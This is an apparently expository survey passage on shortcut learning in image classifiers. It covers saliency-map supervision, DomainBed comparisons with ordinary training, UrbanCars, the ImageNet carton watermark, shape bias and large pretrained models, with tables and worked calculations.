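| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

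On pneumonia, ActDiff improved AUC the most, though its maps became slightly worse. GradMask had the best maps but classified no better than chance. On the heart task, scrambled training had the highest AUC but one of the lowest overlaps between its maps and the human marks. Choosing among these networks by their maps would often have led to a worse classifier.

The marks helped in several cases, so the result counts more against using maps to diagnose a classifier than against using marks to train one. But this benefit is uncertain, because the gains on the heart task are small compared with the variation between runs. Ross and colleagues' penalty, which had worked perfectly on digits with grey squares, helped on neither task. Viviano and colleagues also chose each method's settings on validation images with the reversed link, which a developer without target images couldn't do. When they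 removed the planted link from the pneumonia data, ordinary training reached 0.76, no other method beat it, and ActDiff fell to 0.60.

They caution that their samples were small and their shifts large. The circle is also a crude mark that no doctor would draw to show an enlarged heart. In an artificial task where the shortcut was always in a corner, better maps did go with better predictions. The X-ray results may differ because a shortcut in an X-ray is not confined to one place.

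### Shortcuts inside the marked region

A human mark limits where in an image the network may look, but not which features it may use there. Suppose a network recognises cats by their outline with a weight of 1 and by their fur with a weight of 2. Both features lie inside the region marked as the cat, so the mask is 0 for both and the gradient penalty is zero whatever the weights are. The importance map covers only the cat, but if the cat has elephant skin, the score becomes $1 - 2 = -1$ and the network misclassifies it. Such marks can suppress the use of the background but have no direct effect on a preference for texture.

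X-rays from two hospitals may likewise differ in contrast or sharpness throughout the image, including the lungs. The camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied also appear in every part of a picture. The corrected leaf classifier may be another case. About half of the infected samples had no visible spots, yet it classified such samples, partly from wavelengths that people can't see. It may have found early signs of the disease or some other difference between the two groups of leaves, and its maps would look the same in both cases.

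A network can also keep using the background without being penalized. In the earlier sea turtle example, the network relied on the water but the gradient there was zero, so marking the water as irrelevant would add no penalty. Maps from the last convolutional layer, which both the leaf classifier and CAMAL use, can also mislead. Each location in that layer draws on a large area of the image, so a bright spot over the bird may include information about the water around it.

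These errors matter because people rely on maps when deciding whether to trust a model. In a survey of 106 people by Schramowski and colleagues, wrong explanations reduced trust in a model even when all its recent predictions were correct, and correct explanations sometimes raised trust when the model was still making mistakes. A map that only looks right could make people trust a network that still uses a shortcut. A more direct test of whether the network uses a suspected cue is to change the cue and count how many answers change. If the cue is inside the object, such as fur, the test has to include changes to the object itself.

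## When suppression fails

Researchers who introduce a method for suppressing features usually report that it beats ordinary training. Some of that advantage may come from an unequal comparison, for example if the ordinarily trained network was smaller or less carefully tuned. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ordinary training with thirteen specialised algorithms, using the same networks, augmentation and number of tuning attempts for each. Under these conditions, no algorithm had a clear advantage over ordinary training.

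### Ordinary training with equal tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, DomainBed, has seven image collections: two sets of altered handwritten digits, PACS, the camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues, and three others. Each domain in a collection serves once as the target while the algorithm trains on the rest. On all collections except the digits, the algorithms start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Each algorithm gets 20 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in total.

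Somebody then has to pick one of the 20 networks, and in domain generalization there are no target images to help. They compared three ways of picking:

- Source validation takes the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the source domains.
- Leaving one domain out means training without one source domain, testing on it, and repeating this for each source domain. The settings with the best average win, and the developer retrains with them on all the source domains.
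- Target validation uses held-out images from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark, but it gives an idea of how much a better choice could achieve.

The table shows the average accuracy over the seven collections for ordinary training and five of the other algorithms. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains.

| Algorithm | Source validation | One domain left out | Target validation |
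|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Self-challenging (RSC) | 66.1% | 62.7% | 68.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in the middle column of their table, where it leads by 1.8 points, but they found none of the improvements statistically significant.

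RSC, which mutes a network's dominant features, lost its published advantage over ordinary training when it was tested in DomainBed. Its developers had reported an average accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, also with a ResNet-50. In DomainBed, RSC reached 85.2% with source validation, while ordinary training reached 85.5%. With target validation, RSC was still half a point behind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that a better implementation of a method might still beat ordinary training, so they don't claim to have refuted the earlier work.

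The size of the network mattered more than the algorithm. Across the five collections of natural images, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points on average, while augmentation added only half a point. The effect of augmentation varied widely between collections. On the camera-trap pictures, it raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 35.0% to 40.0%, possibly because its random colour changes and greyscale imitate the difference between cameras with white and infrared flash. On two other collections, it lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about a point.

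In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) describe augmentation as "feature removal", because a network learns to ignore whatever the augmentation varies. By that description, the "ordinary" training in DomainBed already includes mild suppression. The comparison therefore measures how much the specialised algorithms add to standard augmentation, which is less than the total effect of suppression.

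### Choosing a model without the target domain

On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization clearly outperforms ordinary training only when models are selected by validation on the target domain. It scored 67.7% against 57.8% with target validation, but 52.0% against 51.5% with source validation. The hyperparameter search had therefore produced networks that relied less on colour, but source validation did not select them because colour also predicts the label in held-out source images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

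The same problem makes the near-ties in the table hard to interpret. Most of the algorithms become ordinary training at some settings, such as a penalty of zero. If a misaligned feature helps in the source domains, choosing settings by source validation will tend to give a weak penalty, and the algorithm will score about as well as ordinary training whether or not a stronger penalty would have helped in the test domain. DomainBed tests an algorithm together with a rule for choosing settings, so its scores don't show which of the two failed.

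Most of DomainBed's collections lack a single planted cue like the water in Waterbirds. Their domains differ in drawing style, place or photographer, so a method that removes one particular cue may have little to remove. Group DRO gives more weight to whole domains with high losses in DomainBed, whereas in the Waterbirds experiments it weighted combinations of bird and background. Its poor average in the table therefore doesn't contradict its gains on Waterbirds.

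Later work mostly confirmed that ordinary training performs well. Sivaprasad (2021), in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that ordinary training consistently beat existing methods, and that the choice of pretrained network, augmentation and optimiser mattered more than the specialised techniques. *ERM++* (2023) proposed an improved version of ordinary training as the baseline that new methods should beat.

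Others criticised DomainBed itself. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code and random seeds did not reproduce the published results, because they led to different hyperparameters. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), information about the target domain could leak in when researchers choose which range of settings to search. The protocol also allows different settings for each target domain, whereas a deployed model has to handle many domains with the same settings. These are fair objections to the exact scores, but they don't obviously show that the specialised methods are better than ordinary training, which was evaluated in the same way.

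At the end of 2024, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reported that researchers still rarely compared methods for handling shortcuts with similar ones, partly because different groups use different names for the same problem.

### Backgrounds that still help

A method can remove exactly the intended feature and still lower accuracy if that feature also predicts the label in the target domain. Wang, He and colleagues saw this happen when they tested HEX, their method for projecting out texture, on the Office collection, which has pictures of 31 kinds of object from three domains (Amazon, a webcam and a digital SLR camera). They used a small network that classified objects from hand-designed image descriptors, rather than a full image network. HEX added the co-occurrence matrix and projected out its contribution.

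| Source domains | Target domain | Without HEX | With HEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, webcam | SLR | 40.5% | 34.3% |
| Amazon, SLR | Webcam | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| SLR, webcam | Amazon | 11.2% | 14.7% |

The webcam and SLR pictures show the same objects, often against the same backgrounds, while the Amazon pictures have quite different backgrounds. Wang, He and colleagues therefore argue that the results favour HEX. A classifier that ignored the background would do worse than one that used it in the first two tests and better in the third, as HEX does.

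The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the backgrounds. The texture features may also have carried information about the objects. The 2.2-point drop in the second row is smaller than the 3.4-point standard deviation across HEX's five runs. The other two differences are more convincing.

Suppressing the background protects a classifier in domains where the background is misleading, but it can greatly reduce accuracy where the background still predicts the class. Suppose there are two classes, and an object's shape indicates the correct one in 75% of images in every domain, while the background does so in 90% of source images. A model that uses only shape is 75% accurate everywhere, while a model that follows the background is 90% accurate where the link between background and class is the same as in the source images and 10% accurate where it is reversed. Which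 model is better depends on the target domain, which the developer knows nothing about in domain generalization.

Unlabelled images from the target would allow a compromise. Let $\rho$ be the unknown share of target images in which the background points to the right class. If shape and background make their errors independently, they will agree on a share of

$$a = 0.75\rho + 0.25(1-\rho)$$

of the images, and we can solve this for $\rho$:

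$$\rho = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.5}$$

Measuring $a$ requires no labels. If the two cues agree on 70% of the target images, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the background is worth keeping. If they agree on half, the background carries no information about the label, and if they agree on only 30%, its link with the label has reversed.

The calculation works only if the shape rule is equally accurate in every domain, so it can't replace the search for core features. It also fails if the two cues tend to be wrong on the same images. In pictures taken at night, for example, a classifier may misjudge both the animal and the scenery, and the shared errors would count as agreement and make the background look more reliable than it is. Using unlabelled target images also changes the problem from domain generalization to domain adaptation, though the 2020 version of the DomainBed paper names algorithms that adapt themselves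 at test time as a promising direction.

### Reducing one shortcut and strengthening another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real image collections have many, and a network that stops using one may rely more heavily on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to measure this. Each image shows a car against a background, with a second object to the car's right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, 95% of city cars have an urban background and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with rural backgrounds, such as forest roads, and rural objects, such as cows, in the same proportions.

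The two cues are independent of each other for a given type of car, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the training set has 8,000 images, so both cues are misleading in 20 of them. In the test set, all combinations of car type and cues are equally common.

Li and colleagues tried Group DRO with labels for both cues and with labels for only one. They report how far accuracy drops from its level on the training mix, and the table converts these drops back into accuracies. The last row is their own method.

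| Training | Same mix as in training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

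With background labels alone, the network coped much better with misleading backgrounds, but its accuracy fell by 17 points when the object beside the car was misleading. Object labels alone had the opposite effect. Two other methods that reweight or resample with labels for one cue had the same problem. Each of the middle two columns is based on about 125 test images, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the differences here are far larger.

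The last column improved in every case, even when a single group got worse. Alavi proves that removing another shortcut can never lower the worst-case score in the linear model described earlier. It can still make the answer wrong for a group that the shortcut had helped. In the example with saliences of 1 for shape, 2 for position and 4 for colour, removing colour did this when only the position was reversed. When colour and position are both reversed, removing colour raises the worst score from $1 - 2 - 4 = -5$ to $1 - 2 = -1$, though the answer is still wrong.

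The proof assumes that training randomises the removed cues in every image. When Alavi edited half of the images in a simulation, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. General augmentation also lacks this guarantee. On the UrbanCars images where both cues are misleading, CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, lowered accuracy from 28.4% to 10.1%.

Methods that look for exceptions without labels can also pick up one shortcut and miss the other. After one pass through the training images, an ordinary network's answers on UrbanCars matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were around 71%. Which shortcut Just Train Twice corrects therefore depends on when it stops training its first network. When Li and colleagues stopped after one pass, the accuracy drop for misleading backgrounds shrank from 15.3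 points to 8.1, but the drop for misleading objects grew from 11.2 to 13.3. Stopping after two passes reduced the drop for objects to 5.3 points but increased the drop for backgrounds to 23.3.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training pictures in the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently because box factories put their names on their product photographs. No carton picture in the validation set has one, so the problem did not show up in the usual accuracy figures.

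Laying a transparent watermark over every validation picture exposed the models' use of watermarks as a cue for cartons. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4% over all classes, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark's characters did not have to match those in the training pictures. Across all the models tested, accuracy over all classes fell by an average of 10.7 points.

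They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on altered images and measured its dependence on several cues at once. Training on stylised images reduced the dependence on texture, but the watermark then raised carton accuracy by 36 points instead of 30. Training on images with new backgrounds had the same side effect. This evidence is much weaker than that from UrbanCars. The validation set has 50 pictures per class, so six points amount to three pictures of cartons, and the changes on the other tests of untreated cues were mostly fractions of a point. Retraining only the last layer may also have kept the effects small.

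The Last Layer Ensemble avoids the conflict by training several last layers on the same features, each on one kind of altered image. Another classifier predicts which alteration a test image most resembles, and the layers' outputs are weighted by that prediction. On UrbanCars, the method swaps exactly the backgrounds and objects that the dataset's makers pasted in, which partly explains its excellent results. It needs a complete list of the shortcuts, and Li and colleagues leave unknown shortcuts to future work.

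Tests can also miss shortcuts that nobody thought to check for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a good score on images without a known shortcut confirms that the model avoids that shortcut, but not that it uses features relevant to the task. For example, testing ImageNet models only for reliance on texture and background would have missed their reliance on the watermark.

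### Features that carry both kinds of information

Suppression is simplest when the core and misaligned features are separate, like a bird and its background. But often a single property of an image combines both. For example, the texture of an animal's coat in a photo may depend on both the species and the camera's sharpness. A method that removes this texture also removes information about the species.

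The loss can be calculated for HEX. Suppose four images, two of each class, have labels $y = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. A misaligned cue, such as sharpness, has values $d = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, which are unrelated to the label in these images. The network's combined scores are $F_A = 2y + d = (3, 1, -1, -3)$, which classify all four images correctly.

If the texture scores contain only the misaligned cue, so that $F_G = d$, the projection subtracts $d$ and leaves $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, which is all of the evidence about the class. But suppose texture also reflects the species and $F_G = y + d = (2, 0, 0, -2)$. The best prediction of $F_A$ from these scores is 1.5 times $F_G$, and the projection leaves

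$$F_L = (3, 1, -1, -3) - (3, 0, 0, -3) = (0, 1, -1, 0)$$

The method would now train on a score of zero for two images that the network had classified correctly. For the other two, it would keep half of the evidence it kept before.

Wang, He and colleagues saw a mild version of this. HEX slightly lowered accuracy on plain handwritten digits, which have no misleading texture to remove, because the texture module had learned a little about the digits and the projection discarded it. They had chosen the co-occurrence matrix after comparing it with two other classic image descriptors, and it carried the least information about the digits in most of their tests. They acknowledge that it can't be completely free of such information.

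On the Office objects, applying the projection at test time as well as in training reduced accuracy to 21.6% on the SLR pictures, 15.1% on the webcam pictures and 5.5% on the Amazon pictures. Guessing would give about 3%. This variant had done about as well as the others on synthetic data, where the researchers controlled the link between texture and class. One possible reason for the difference is that texture is more useful for identifying real objects.

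Medical images are an especially difficult case because some classifiers of blood and tissue depend heavily on colour. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning by Lucieri and co-authors that a mixture of cues is essential in medical imaging and that making a model rely more on shape may be counterproductive.

Muting small parts of an image doesn't necessarily separate the cues either. *MiMu* (2025) describes a method for transformers that works on single pixels or on tokens, the small pieces into which a transformer divides its input. The method performed less well when several shortcuts were present, possibly because one token can contain information from more than one shortcut. According to the paper, it is still unknown how shortcuts interact inside transformers.

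### Edits that damage the object

Entanglement also affects methods that alter the training images. An image generator that replaces a background may change the animal too, and Alavi calculates how many such bad edits training can tolerate when the automatic validator fails to reject them. Let $p$ be the share of images in which the core feature points to the right label, and $R$ the total salience of the shortcuts that the edits do not cover. A shortcut that agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the images has a salience of $\ln(\rho/(1-\rho))$ here. With balanced classes, the classifier stays right in every group whose core feature is intact as long as the share of bad edits is below

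$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-R}}$$

For $p = 0.98$ and two uncovered shortcuts that are right 90% and 70% of the time, $R$ is 3.04 and $\delta^*$ is 2.7%. Extending the edits to cover the weaker shortcut raises $\delta^*$ to 8.3%, and covering both raises it to 50%. A validator that is strict enough for a nearly complete set of edits may therefore be far too lenient for a partial one.

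The limit can fall to zero if the training data contain no natural exceptions to the shortcut. In one of Alavi's simulations with such data, a single bad edit among 1,000 training points reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 gradient steps. The core feature contradicted the label in that example, so a linear classifier could fit every example only by relying on the uncovered shortcut. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance of bad edits, and according to the theory, one natural exception would also prevent the collapse. The result applies to linear models that fit every training example, but networks trained on images were also sensitive to bad edits.

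### Shape bias as a target

Some methods try to make a network prefer shape to texture, as people do, rather than remove a named shortcut. This helps only if shape bias is associated with robustness. In a 2025 review of the literature, Burgert and colleagues conclude that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises. Earlier results from Hermann and colleagues on sketches, and results on adversarial training, support this conclusion.

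The formula for shape bias is part of the problem, because it ignores answers that match neither cue. Suppose one network classifies 40% of images with conflicting cues by shape and 10% by texture, while another classifies 8% by shape and 2% by texture. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the second network's answers match either cue on only 10% of the images, compared with 50% for the first.

A network trained to prefer shape can still keep a strong shortcut, because the shape it uses may belong to the wrong object. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images, which makes networks rely mostly on shape. The watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Chinese characters have outlines, and stylised training doesn't teach a network to ignore them. Over all classes, the stylised network classified 42.8%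 of the watermarked pictures correctly, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary network. It was also less accurate on unmarked pictures (60.1% against 76.1%), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape bias.

Shape bias can still help describe what a change in training did. But as a target, it leaves out the background, watermarks, camera traces and every other cue that is neither the object's texture nor its shape.

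### Large pretrained models

Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images often classify sketches and paintings more accurately than any network in DomainBed, without any method for suppressing features. Li and colleagues compared several of these models with networks trained only on ImageNet. This table shows the large vision transformers they tested. MAE first learns to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, SWAG trains on 3.6 billion Instagram images, and CLIP learns from captioned web images. The second column shows accuracy on ImageNet pictures repainted by style transfer. The last two columns show how much accuracy drops on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, and how much it drops when an object's background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class.

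| Model | Stylised images, accuracy | Renditions, points lost | Random background, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.2% | 53.2 | 6.5 |
| MAE | 23.5% | 36.5 | 3.5 |
| MAE with Last Layer Ensemble | 29.5% | 34.6 | 2.8 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned | 24.6% | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| CLIP | 15.3% | 6.3 | 3.7 |

CLIP lost only 6.3 points on renditions, which people had made and put on the web, but it did worse than the ordinary network on stylised images, which a program had made for research. Both kinds of image lack the object's usual texture, so CLIP had probably not learned to do without texture in general. SWAG lost far less than MAE on renditions, but the two did about equally well on stylised images.

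The most likely explanation is that the web collections contain many drawings and paintings, so these were no longer a new domain for the models. The same may be true of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, because Wang, Ge and colleagues found them through web searches. The comparison can't show how much of the success this explains. Even people find stylised images hard to recognise, and CLIP classified all the images without any training on ImageNet. A direct test would be to remove the drawings from the web collection and train the same model again.

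A developer who needs a model to recognise sketches may not need to know why it can. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect some labelled cartoons, and web-scale pretraining does something similar. The reason matters when the next domain rarely appears on the web, such as scans from a new hospital.

Pretraining on web data can also introduce new shortcuts. LAION, a collection used to train some versions of CLIP, contains watermarked pictures of cartons, and a watermark raised the tested CLIP models' accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. SWAG's dependence on backgrounds varied with how it was adapted to ImageNet. When only a new last layer was trained, a smaller version of SWAG dropped 10.4 points on random backgrounds, about twice as much as an ordinary network of the same design. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the drop to 4.4 points.

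Suppression still helped MAE. The Last Layer Ensemble made MAE less dependent on all the cues tested and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by only 0.1 points. The gain on stylised images is weak evidence, since the model had trained on images made by the same kind of style transfer. The 1.8-point gain on renditions is better evidence. MAE was pretrained only on ImageNet, so this 2023 result doesn't show what suppression would add to a model trained on billions of web images.

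In Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 tests, CLIP did far worse than background swapping on Waterbirds but better on the hardest pictures of dogs in Spawrious. Large pretrained models seem to need suppression mainly when their own training images contain the same misleading link between object and background, as they probably do for waterbirds and water.

### Where suppression has helped

In the clear successes, someone knew which cue was misleading and could change it without damaging the object, and the link between cue and label broke in the target domain. Background swapping on Waterbirds and random convolutions on sketches both meet these conditions. The network also needs another feature from which it can learn the label. Colour photographs of diseased leaves provided too little other information about the label, and the correction only partly worked there.

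In Alavi's model, not every shortcut has to be removed, and the smallest set whose removal is enough consists of the strongest shortcuts. Alavi turned this into a training method that uses a network's mistakes to propose image edits and keeps the edits that change the network's output most. When the method could choose from the exact operations used to build the benchmarks, it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. When image generators had to make the edits, it still improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks, but by less than with the exact edits.
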